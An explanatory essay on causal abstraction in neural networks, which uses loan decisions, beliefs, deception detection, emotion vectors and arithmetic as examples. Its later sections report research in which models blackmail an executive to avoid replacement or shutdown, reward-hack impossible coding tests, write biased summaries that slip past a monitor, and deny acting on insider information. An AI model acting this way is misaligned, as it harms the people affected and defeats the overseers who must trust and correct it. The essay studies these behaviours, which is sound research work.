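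To decide which lower-level detail can be left out, we produce each lower-level state by intervention and group together the states with the same effect. With inputs of 0 and 1, h1 and h2 have three possible states: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Whatever the second pair is, the last two give the same answer and (0, 0) gives the opposite one. Grouping the last two produces a variable with the values "equal" and "unequal", which Geiger and colleagues built into the network. We would find this variable even if nobody had thought of it beforehand. If we allow other inputs and want to explain the raw output, we need a separate group for each value of p.

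The method also supports the preference for proportional causes, such as "over 40% or not" rather than "45% or 36%". If a variable has determinate effects, so does any finer version of it, but the reverse doesn't hold. The claim about the coarser variable is therefore logically stronger.

One can also start with the cause and ask how precisely to describe the effect. In *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024) recommend choosing the most specific description of the effect on which the cause still has a definite influence. If the second pair is equal, "the first pair was unequal" has a definite effect on the answer, but its effect on the raw output is ambiguous once inputs can differ by 2 as well as by 1. Similarly, "the ratio was over 40%" may explain a refusal without explaining the network's exact score for "refuse". Eberhardt and colleagues add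 that there may be no single best description, because two equally detailed ways of merging outcomes can both make the effect definite.

### An ambiguous variable inside a network

In the equality network, the counterpart of total cholesterol is T, the sum of all four units in the first hidden layer, h1 to h4. On the 16 inputs made of 0s and 1s, T perfectly predicts the answer, which is yes when T is 0 or 2 and no when T is 1. Someone who looked only at these runs could reasonably propose T as the reason for the answer.

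But there is more than one way to set T to 2. If one unit from each pair is 1, both pairs are unequal and the answer is yes. If h1 is 2 and the other units are 0, only the first pair is unequal and the answer is no. So T no longer has a definite effect once the inputs can include a 2.

A variable that combines two others is harder to notice in a large network. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the lender's network that seems to represent "financial strain" but actually combines a direction for the debt ratio with one for the number of children. Later layers use only the ratio. Pushing the activations along the combined direction always changes both in the same proportion, so the experiment gives a consistent result, as a trial of a single drug would.

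Copying the strain value from different applicants wouldn't expose the problem either, because each copy moves the activations along the same line. The researcher has to reach the same strain value in different ways, for example by changing the part for debt in one run and the part for children in another. If the decisions differ, the reason should cite the debt ratio rather than "financial strain".

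The ratio needs the same kind of check. An applicant with payments of $1,800 and an income of $4,000 has the same ratio, 45%, as one with payments of $4,500 and an income of $10,000. The lender can copy the whole subspace that supposedly holds the ratio from each applicant into an approved application. If only one copy produces a refusal, the subspace holds something besides the ratio that affects the decision.

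### When the lower-level reason is more stable

A causal claim is *stable* if it still holds when background conditions change. Leaving out a variable is risky if the claim holds only while that variable stays near its usual value. Geiger and colleagues point out that an exact causal abstraction removes this risk, because the variables it drops can't make its predictions wrong. The guarantee covers only the inputs and interventions for which the abstraction holds.

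Outside that range, a lower-level reason can be the more stable one. Suppose we give the equality network numbers of any size, and let q be the sum of h3 and h4. The sums p and q are now the sizes of the differences within the two pairs. According to the high-level model, two unequal pairs always produce a yes. For the pairs (200, 0) and (1, 0), however, p is 200, q is 1, and the output is

199 − 0.99 × 200 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.01

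According to the formula, the network answers no whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other. This rule holds for every input, including equal pairs, whose difference is 0. "Both pairs were unequal" explains a yes well for ordinary inputs, but it fails for extreme ones.

The cholesterol example has the same pattern. In the first set of numbers, raising LDL increases the risk of heart disease whether HDL is low (from 40% to 80%) or high (from 10% to 30%), while raising total cholesterol can either increase or decrease it.

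Other changes favor the higher-level explanation. If we multiply the weights into the first hidden layer by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10, h1 and h2 become ten times larger but every output stays the same. The explanation "h1 was 1" no longer applies, but "the first pair was unequal" still does.

A lender therefore needs to know which changes the reason must hold under. The ratio rule is more likely than a list of activations to hold after engineers retrain the network. If the reason must cover an applicant whose income is a hundred times the average, someone should check the network's arithmetic at that income before relying on the rule.

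### Does the lower level do all the work?

Some philosophers doubt that a high-level variable can cause anything. The best-known argument for this is Jaegwon Kim's *causal exclusion argument* about minds and brains. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* (McDonnell, 2017) sets out a version of it. The argument assumes that physical events have sufficient physical causes, and that mental properties depend on physical properties but are not identical to them. It also assumes that if a physical property is sufficient for an effect, no separate property that depends on it can also cause that effect. It seems to follow that a pain or an intention never causes anyone to act.

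The argument looks especially strong for a neural network. The activations at layer 24, together with the later weights, determine whether the lender's network approves or refuses. Anyone can calculate the result from these without the ratio, and adding the ratio doesn't change it. So if the ratio is something beyond the activations, it appears to have no effect on the decision.

Christian List and Peter Menzies replied in 2009 that a cause must make a difference to its effect, not just be sufficient for it. The effect must occur when the cause is present and not occur when it is absent. A scarlet target is enough to make the pigeon peck, since it pecks at anything red. But if the target hadn't been scarlet, it might have been crimson, and the pigeon would still have pecked, so on this account the peck was caused by the target being red rather than by it being scarlet.

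This reply is attractive partly because it doesn't always favor the higher level. If another pigeon pecks only at scarlet, then scarlet is the cause and red is not. The same test could favor either level for the loan. If the network would still have refused with slightly different activations, as long as the ratio stayed above 40%, the high ratio caused the refusal. If only that exact pattern of activations led to a refusal, the pattern was the cause.

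McDonnell objects that the reply makes too many ordinary claims false. We say that drinking hemlock caused Socrates' death, but another poison would have killed him too. By List and Menzies's standard, the cause was drinking poison, not drinking hemlock in particular. They could answer that no other poison was likely to take the hemlock's place, but their argument about the pigeon did not show that a crimson target was likely to replace the scarlet one.

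In a second case, Suzy throws the only rock and breaks a window. If she hadn't thrown it, Billy would have, and the window would still have broken. Suzy's throw therefore fails the difference-making test, and the best remaining candidate for the cause is "a child's throw". McDonnell considers this plainly wrong, because Suzy broke the window. Woodward's original theory gives the right answer by holding fixed that Billy doesn't throw.

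This matters for experiments on networks because they can contain backups too. If one part of the lender's network refuses applicants with high ratios and a second part takes over when the first fails, they are still refused when the first part is switched off. To see what the first part did, the researcher has to keep the second in its normal, inactive state.

McDonnell suggests that causes that fit their effects closely usually make better explanations, but that a cause that fits less closely is still a cause. If this is right, List and Menzies's answer to Kim fails, because Kim's argument is about what causes what, not which explanation is better.

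Woodward treats proportionality as a matter of degree, so both the activations and the ratio can be causes of the refusal. But Woodward also requires variables to be independently adjustable before we can treat them as separate causes. We can't hold the ratio variable at 45% while setting the activations that encode it to a pattern for 36%, so no experiment could measure what the ratio adds to the effect of those activations.

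Kim could take this as confirmation that the ratio adds nothing to the effect of the activations, but a lender who cites the ratio doesn't need to claim that it does. The lender claims that the activations led to a refusal because they encoded a ratio above 40%, and that any other activations encoding such a ratio would have done the same. If this claim is false, interventions can show it, whichever side is right about exclusion.

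### Whether purpose decides the level

In 2010, the philosopher Angela Potochnik challenged the assumption, common in this debate, that higher-level explanations are better because they are more general. Explanations at different levels can be general in different ways, and the purpose of the explanation determines which kind of generality matters.

For the equality network, the rule about one difference being 199 times the other covers every input. The explanation "both pairs were equal or both were unequal" covers fewer inputs but applies to many other networks, and perhaps to a child doing the same task. An engineer looking for inputs that break the network needs the rule about differences, while a psychologist comparing the network with the child needs the explanation based on equality.

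*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* reports Potochnik's point that scientists often compare explanations that cite different causes, as well as finer and coarser descriptions of one cause. The lender may likewise have to choose between citing the debt ratio and citing a short credit history, and cannot use a rule about levels to decide.

The purpose of an explanation determines which effect to explain and which changes the reason must still hold under, but whether a detail makes a further difference to that effect is a fact about the network. If applicants with the same ratio get different decisions because some are paying off credit cards and others a mortgage, the kind of debt belongs in the reason, even if the lender would prefer a shorter one.

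## Reasons that cite beliefs, intentions or emotions

After a lender finds the variable that led to a refusal, someone has to describe what it represents. Suppose a subspace at layer 24 passes every causal test, so that copying its value from a refused application into an approved one produces a refusal. This subspace could be described as "the debt ratio was over 40%", "the model believed the applicant would default" or "the model distrusted the applicant", and such swaps alone give no reason to prefer one description over the others.

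Calling the reason a belief leads a reader to expect different behavior in other cases than calling it a ratio. If the model believed the applicant would default, a letter confirming a large pay rise next month should weaken that belief. The belief should also affect the model's answer when someone asks for the applicant's chance of default. A ratio calculated from current income might not change with the letter or affect that answer.

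### When a state represents something

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns each into a test. A state of a network represents a property, such as a debt ratio over 40%, if:

1. the state carries information about the property;
2. the network uses that information to perform its task;
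3. the state can be wrong about the property.

Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not a complete definition, and applies them only to parts of a network. If a subspace meets them, that supports the claim "this subspace represents a ratio over 40%", which is narrower than "the model believes the ratio is over 40%".

To test whether a model's activations contain information about a property, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. If the probe is also accurate on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information.

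To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers erase it from the model's internal state and leave the rest of the state alone. Nobody knows how the later layers read the state, so no probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers should still be able to recover the information. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same readings as before. The model's output must then get worse in the expected way. For example, a model that has to continue "the man with the children" might give "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing the information about singular and plural moves both to 50%, the model was using it. If the model switches to "was", the change has damaged something else.

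To test for error, researchers correct the state and check whether the output improves. In Harding's invented example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its state represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the state to "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

This last test matters most when a refusal may be a mistake. Suppose an applicant's real ratio is 30%, but the network treats a yearly payment as a monthly one and the subspace encodes 45%. If setting the subspace to 30% produces an approval, the refusal can be explained by saying that the network represented the ratio as over 40%. It would be false to say that the ratio was over 40%. Calling the state "the state that makes the network refuse" could never reveal this mistake, because that name doesn't mention a ratio that could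 be compared with the real one.

An interchange intervention creates an error of this kind on purpose. In their small circuit, Geiger and colleagues apply the three conditions to B2, which records whether the second pair of inputs matches. If we set B2 to 0 when the pair matches, B2 misrepresents the pair and the circuit gives the wrong answer. Copying a ratio of 36% into our applicant's run likewise makes the subspace misrepresent the applicant.

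The earlier controls are still needed. Geiger and colleagues find that all three conditions hold even for the circuit in which nothing depends on D1, if we accept the contrived translation that locates B1 at D1.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the condition about error, since a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success in a particular task. Correcting such a representation might not improve the output, so Harding's test could miss a real error. The paper also objects to defining representation relative to one task, as Harding does, because this makes the resulting claims less general. A claim limited to loan applications is general enough to explain one refusal. But a reason that cites a belief needs evidence from several kinds of answer, because people expect a belief to influence more than one.

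### Predicting many answers from one belief

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a model's answers fit together as if they came from a single belief. This standard resembles *interpretationism*, the philosophical view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Smolin and Wilder don't argue that interpretationism is correct.

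For each case, they assume a hidden number z between 0 and 1. It stands for the model's degree of belief in some yes-or-no fact, such as that a patient has kidney disease. When a prompt asks for a probability, the answers should scatter around z. When it asks for a decision, the chance of a "yes" follows the rule

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

The odds of something with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Each decision has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If β is 2 and α is 1.39, for example, the odds of "yes" are four times the square of the odds of z:

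| Belief (z) | Odds of z | Odds of "yes" | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 33% | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 67% | 2 | 16 | 94% |

This model usually says yes once its belief passes one third. A larger β would make the change more abrupt.

Smolin and Wilder keep the rules this simple because a single number could encode any behavior if the rules were flexible enough. Flexible alignment maps had the same problem, since they could make a network appear to follow almost any algorithm.

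They collected 16 outputs for each of 500 cases in three domains. The cases were patients who might need a test for chronic kidney disease, players who might be the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. The table shows what the 16 outputs could look like for one patient.

| Kind of output | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | How likely is the disease, from 0 to 1? |
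| Choice from five categories | 2 | How likely is it, from "very unlikely" to "very likely"? |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient have the test? |
| Decision with a stated threshold | 4 | Say yes if the probability is above 20%. |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not. |
| Decision with stated costs | 4 | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as a false alarm. |

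The last three examples are the same problem in different words, since in each, saying yes is the better choice when the probability is above 20%. The other versions used thresholds of 33.3%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the rules on some of the cases and tested them on new ones. They estimated z from a model's probability judgments and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by *concordance*, the share of pairs that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. Highly capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95. Less capable models scored much lower, roughly in line with their general ability. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

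For the most capable models, rules fitted on two domains and two of the three wordings made accurate predictions for the third domain and the third wording. Asking once for a probability also gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to say yes when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

These results justify using "belief" to summarize how a capable model answers related questions. They don't show what happens inside the model, and Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief requires any particular internal state. Two very different networks could fit the results equally well. One might compute a single estimate of risk and use it for every answer. Another might run a separate computation on the application for each answer, and the answers would agree because they all depend on the same facts. "The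 model refused because it believed the applicant would default" describes only the network with the shared estimate.

A lender could distinguish the two by combining this method with interchange interventions. It would find a subspace that predicts z, then replace the subspace's value with the one from another application. If the network has a shared estimate, the stated probability, the bets and the loan decision should all change by about the amounts that the fitted rules predict. If only the decision changes, the subspace may be part of the reason for the refusal, but it isn't the belief behind the other answers.

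The lender also has to examine the run that led to the refusal, because a model that reasons before it refuses may reach an estimate that a new run on the same application wouldn't reproduce. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before.

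### Why an intention to deceive is harder to establish

For a lender to say that its model misled an applicant or an auditor, the model must have more than a belief about the applicant. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A detector for such deception needs test cases that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the paper argues that researchers don't yet have enough of them.

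In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decisions. The training rewarded favoring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically, which influenced the decisions without triggering the monitor.

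The model's more critical summaries for some nationalities could have come from a plan to fool the monitor or just from a learned habit. Smith and colleagues guess it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they say further investigation is needed to tell. "The model wrote more critical summaries for these nationalities" is accurate in either case, while "The model hid its discrimination" is accurate only if there was a plan.

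They compare this with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may have learned that whining opens the door without knowing what its owner believes. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly skeptical, it is probably acting from habit.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model is lying or writing fiction. In one prompt from MASK, a widely used test of honesty, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, which MASK would count as dishonest, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. Newer and larger models mostly rated MASK's prompts as unlikely to occur in real use. Gemini may have been writing a story rather than trying to mislead anyone.

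A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba. When asked to stop roleplaying, Gemini almost always dropped the characters from MASK but seldom dropped the Qwen identity. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. So Gemini may be sincere when it falsely says that it is Qwen.

These cases are hard because we usually infer a belief from an action and a goal. If a hungry dog ignores a bowl, we conclude it doesn't know there is food inside. With a language model, we are often unsure of the goal as well as the belief. In a conversation, the model's statements are its only actions, so we can't catch it doing something that contradicts what it says. Smolin and Wilder had an easier task, since many of their prompts stated the payoffs and nothing in them rewarded a false answer.

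The obvious workarounds don't solve the problem. Looking only for statements that the model believes are false still requires us to know what it believes. Training a chosen belief into a model does too, because we then have to check that the training worked. Labels based on a model's written reasoning miss any deception that doesn't appear in that reasoning.

### From a misleading answer to a deceptive model

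Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, identifies four errors that people make when they infer deception from a misleading answer.

| Error | What people conclude too soon |
|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model had already made the choice that it reports later. |
| Selection misattribution | The model favored the answer that it gave. |
| Utility misattribution | The model favored a false answer because misleading someone was useful. |
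| Emergence misattribution | The model came up with the deceptive strategy itself. |

Shkolnikov tested for each error in two models whose weights are public, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

In the deferred commitment test, the models had to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so all runs were in the same internal state and none could hold a choice that the others lacked. When later asked what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the options. When the prompt had stated the secret choice, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. So the models could keep a secret choice, but a later answer didn't show that they had made one.

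Selection misattribution can occur because many systems pick each word at random, in proportion to its probability. In one experiment, models answered yes-or-no questions about an equipment log and sometimes gave the false answer even when they had assigned the true one a higher probability. Where the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false. The same problem arises when a lender's system samples its decisions. If the network gives "approve" a probability of 80% but the system draws "refuse", the network's preference can't be the reason for the refusal.

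Shkolnikov tested whether usefulness matters with a fictional trading program that has acted on an illegal tip. Its manager, Amy, asks whether it had inside information. In one version Amy already knows about the tip, so a denial can't mislead her. The preference for denying was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when she didn't know. Evidence of this kind would distinguish a plan from the dog's habit, but the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively worded questions, and only 8 points and 1 point for negatively worded ones.

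The program's stated goal explained less than one might expect, since telling it to maximize returns made denial more likely even when denial would forfeit the gains. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models didn't reliably identify which answer would cost money.

The last test examined where the strategy came from. In one condition, the prompt included a goal and a motive for hiding the tip. In another, it also included an instruction to attribute the trade to public analysis. This instruction raised the preference for hiding the tip by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so the models didn't simply work out the same strategy from the goal and the motive. Even without the instruction, a strategy could have come from the training text, so the experiment doesn't identify its origin.

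This evidence is narrow because it comes from one researcher, two models of similar size, a guessing game, a log and variations on one fictional scenario. Most measurements compare the probabilities of a few fixed answers, which may not predict what an AI agent would do over a long task. The trading result supports the claim that the model was more likely to deny the tip when the listener didn't know about it, at least for some wordings, but not the claim that the model wanted to protect its gains.

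Someone explaining a decision may not need to determine where a goal came from. If a lender instructs a model to protect profits, and the model stops giving misleading answers when those instructions are removed, the stated reason should include the instructions, whether or not the model also has its own goals.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes internal states that researchers named after emotions. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding". They then ran the stories through the model, recorded its activations and extracted a characteristic pattern, called an *emotion vector*, for each emotion.

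The vectors respond to more than emotional words. Each is most active on passages that clearly involve its emotion. In a set of prompts that differ only in the stated dose, a user asks for advice after taking the painkiller Tylenol. As the dose rises to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector becomes less active.

The researchers then studied the model in a fictional scenario where it works as a company's email assistant. The model learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The "desperate" vector became active when the model read other people's desperate emails. Its activation also rose sharply as the model reasoned about how little time remained and decided to blackmail the executive.

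The researchers tested whether the vector influenced the decision by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model runs. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%. Anthropic says that the released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

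Steering had similar effects on *reward hacking*, in which a model passes a test without doing the intended work. The researchers set programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, the time limit for adding up a list of numbers was too short, and the model found a shortcut that worked only for the lists in the tests. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt and subsided once the shortcut passed. Steering toward "desperate" increased such cheating, and steering toward "calm" reduced it. When the model was steered toward "desperate", its written reasoning sometimes stayed composed even as the cheating increased, so a reader might have found no sign of the vector's influence.

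Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behavior that resemble those of a person feeling an emotion and that depend on the model's internal representations of emotion concepts. It doesn't claim that the model feels anything.

Goldenberg and Gross think that even this goes too far. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes are part of the emotion. They see no such changes in Claude and conclude that it has learned to represent emotion concepts. They also argue that a consistent "fear" vector is unlike human fear, whose patterns of brain activity vary between people and occasions.

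The argument from variability is the weaker of the two. The researchers looked for one characteristic pattern per word, so they would have obtained one vector for "afraid" however much the individual cases differed. The argument about reorganization is stronger because such reorganization has yet to be shown. Goldenberg and Gross note that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, but how much weight a language model gives to earlier words depends on its activations. Steering could therefore change what the model attends to, and researchers could measure whether this change resembles the one fear causes in people.

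### Did the model act out of desperation?

There is good evidence that the "desperate" vector carries information, but we have to specify what that information is about. Anthropic found that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. While Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and afterwards they may go back to tracking Claude's. An active "desperate" vector can therefore mean that the executive is desperate or that the next sentence should sound desperate.

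There is also evidence that the model uses this information. The fall from 22% to 0% is more relevant than the rise to 72%, because steering prevented blackmail that occurred without it. But the researchers changed two vectors together to get these figures, and pushing a state toward calm does more than erase information about desperation. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, as did adding a moderate amount of "angry". With a large amount of "angry", the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. To single out desperation, one would have to show that changing it barely affects such neighboring states.

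To test the condition about error, we would need a case where the state is wrong. Suppose the company cancels the replacement, but the "desperate" vector stays high and the model still resorts to blackmail. If lowering the vector to the level typical of safe situations stops the blackmail, the state had misrepresented the situation. Raising the vector in a calm scenario creates such an error artificially, but doesn't show that the model makes such errors on its own.

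There is therefore good evidence that, in the early version of the model, a state associated with desperation makes blackmail more likely in these scenarios. Someone who says the model "acted out of desperation" is also claiming that the state belonged to the assistant rather than to another character, and that it made the difference in that particular run.

### How steering differs from swapping

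Steering and interchange interventions can both move activations along one direction, but they differ in how the distance is set. Let v be a direction of length one, and let b and s be the positions of the base and source activations along it. An interchange intervention adds (s − b) × v to the base, which moves it to a position that a real input produced. Steering adds c × v, where the researcher chooses c. For example, if ordinary runs lie between 0 and 6, with the base at 2 and the source at 5, the interchange intervention moves the base to 5. Steering with c = 10 moves the base from 2 to 12, outside the ordinary range.

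Steering with a large c can show that a state can change a decision even if the state seldom varies enough to do so, as in the mortgage experiment with applicants' names. Steering can stay within the normal range if c is small, and swapping along a direction can leave that range in other ways, as it did when it switched on a dormant unit. The two methods therefore overlap, but a steering result is hard to interpret without knowing how c compares with normal variation.

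Interchange interventions also usually test more specific predictions than steering experiments do. For an interchange intervention, the high-level model predicts the result for each pair of inputs, including pairs for which nothing should change, and the IIA is the share of those predictions that are correct. In a steering experiment, researchers usually predict only that some behavior will become more or less common, and many different names for the vector could lead to the same prediction. For example, we would expect more blackmail whether the vector was named "desperate", "under time pressure" or "less inhibited".

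A state can also reveal a decision without being a good way to control it. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a LessWrong post, describes a scenario in which Gemma 3 12B faces shutdown and resorts to blackmail in about two-thirds of runs on the same prompt. One direction inside the model revealed the choice, but steering along it had little success. Steering along a nearby direction from "calm" to "desperate" raised or lowered the blackmail rate. The direction that best predicts a decision may therefore only record a result that the network computed elsewhere.

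An interchange test of desperation could use two versions of the email scenario that differ only in the deadline, which is seven minutes or seven weeks. Suppose the blackmail rates are 22% and 6% respectively. We copy the position along the "desperate" direction from short-deadline runs into long-deadline runs. If desperation explains the difference, the rate should rise from 6% to about 22%. If it stays near 6%, the deadline affects the decision through something other than desperation. Estimating each rate to within five percentage points takes about 740 runs, by the error bound for a fixed number of independent runs.

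We would then repeat the test with a direction for time pressure, using pairs of scenarios in which time pressure and desperation occur separately. For example, someone booking a train may be short of time but not desperate, while someone with a long illness may be desperate despite having plenty of time. If only the time-pressure direction produces the effect, "it acted out of desperation" incorrectly describes a real cause.

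To explain one particular run, we would restart it many times from just before the decision, both with the desperation state unchanged and with it set to the level found in runs with the long deadline. If blackmail is nearly as common after the change, desperation didn't make the difference in that run, even if steering can raise the average blackmail rate to 72%.

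## Checking the reason a model gives for itself

A lender can also ask the model why it refused the loan. The answer will have its own level of abstraction. A model usually explains arithmetic by describing the method in a school textbook, and usually explains a choice with a first-person account of noticing some things and worrying about others. We can test either kind of answer against a rival, as we would any other proposed reason.

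### Two accounts of 36 + 59

The best-known case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, answered 95. When asked how it got there, it described the pen-and-paper method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

They also traced the computation that produced the 95 and found two paths running in parallel:

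1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. (The labels are approximate, which is why they don't add up exactly.)
2. The other path finds the last digit. A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like one entry in a memorized addition table, and this activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

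The two results together determine the answer, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92. The same features were active when the sum appeared in the longer conversation that included the model's explanation.

The model's explanation is correct at Marr's computational level, because the task was addition and the steps it lists lead to 95. At the algorithmic level, the network does perform one of those steps, using the 6 and the 9 to get the 5. But the traced computation has no carried 1. It uses a rough estimate to make the tens digit 9 instead of 8, which the carry does in the written method.

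A pupil who wants to check the sum can still rely on the model's explanation, but someone who wants to predict the model's mistakes can't. If the correct answer is 95, a person who forgets to carry gets 85. A network whose estimate is too far off would also miss by ten, but it could answer either 85 or 105.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and it separately learned to do sums by whatever internal method produced the right answers.

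### A swap that separates them

Suppose we run the network on 36 + 59 but replace the features for the last digits, 6 and 9, with the features for 1 and 2 from a run on 41 + 22. We leave the features for rough size unchanged. If the network adds digit by digit and carries, it will now get 3 from the last digits, with nothing to carry, and 8 from the tens digits, so it will answer 83. If it combines a rough size with a last digit, it will answer with the number near 92 that ends in 3, which is 93. The swap has to cover every feature precise enough to show whether the last digits add up to ten or more, because a network that computed the carry from features we missed would also answer 93.

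Lindsey and colleagues report a similar swap, but it doesn't distinguish the two accounts. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in citations where the model has to work out the year a journal volume was published. In one citation, the volume is 36 and the journal was founded just after 1959, so the year is 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's answer became 1998. Both 15 and 18 carry a 1, so the written method would also give 1998.

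Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, ran interchange interventions on single digits in several open models. In one pair, the base was 347 + 231 = 578 and the source was 261 + 512 = 773. Copying only the neurons they had linked to the units digit from the source into the base gave 573, which has the source's last digit and the base's other two. This swap produced the predicted number for 51% of addition pairs in Llama 3 8B and 24% in the larger Llama 3 70B. The result supports separate processing of digits, but the main experiments left out sums with a carry, and without a carry the written method makes the same prediction.

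### What the tracing method leaves out

The evidence that Haiku doesn't carry therefore comes mostly from the tracing, so it matters how complete the tracing is. The researchers first trained a *replacement model*, which imitates part of the original network using 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. For a single prompt, they then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output, which produced an *attribution graph*. They removed the graph's weaker connections and grouped related features by hand.

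Lindsey and colleagues list several limits:

- The graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes.
- Even in those cases, the graphs capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.
- The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly. The graph includes the differences as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
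- The method takes as given how the model moves information between words, and doesn't explain it.
- A graph is a hypothesis about the original network, which interventions on that network then have to test. Some of these interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that understanding one graph takes a few hours of human work, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

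Despite these limits, a graph can show that a last-digit path exists, and an intervention can confirm it. But a carry missing from the graph could still be hidden in the error nodes. The claim that the traced computation contains no carry is therefore well supported, while the swap to 83 or 93 would test the stronger claim that the network contains no carry.

Findings in other models make the stronger claim more plausible. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues found no good evidence that Llama 3.1 8B uses a carry variable. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* had earlier described language models that combine an approximate size with exact remainders, such as whether the sum is even or odd.

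### The same sum on circles

Llama 3.1 8B has an addition mechanism that researchers have described in more detail. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the model represents a number as positions on several circles, each of which records the remainder after division by a different number. On the circle for 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position. To add 6 and 8, the model adds the remainders on each circle separately:

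- Dividing by 2, the remainders are 0 and 0, which gives 0.
- Dividing by 5, they are 1 and 3, which gives 4.
- Dividing by 10, they are 6 and 8, which gives 14, or 4 after going once around the circle.

These three results fit 14, but they also fit 4 and 24. The model needs a larger circle, such as the one for 100, to determine the size. Neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so a small error could turn 17 into 16 or 18, while even and odd numbers are on opposite sides of the circle for 2. Goodfire suspects this is why the model has small circles as well as large ones. Haiku similarly gets the rough size from one source and the last digit from another.

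| Account of 36 + 59 | Where the 5 comes from | Where the 9 comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Written method | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 | 3 + 5 + the carried 1 |
| Haiku, as traced | Memorized entry for 6 and 9 | Rough estimate near 92 |
| Circles, as in Llama | 6 + 9 on the circle for 10 | 36 + 59 on the circle for 100 |

On the circle for 10, going past the top discards the ten, so no carry passes from one circle to another.

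Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama uses the same mechanism for months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. To test this, they used DAS to locate the subspace that holds the result and copied its contents from the August question into an unrelated sum. If Llama works this way, it should then output 14. These swaps produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month.

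The same swap can show which step caused a mistake. Llama got many questions wrong when the offset was long, such as "twenty months after October". When it answered a month question incorrectly, copying the result into a sum still revealed the correct total, such as 30, in 63% of interventions. In those cases, Llama added correctly but converted the total to the wrong month. An explanation that it had miscounted the months would identify the wrong step.

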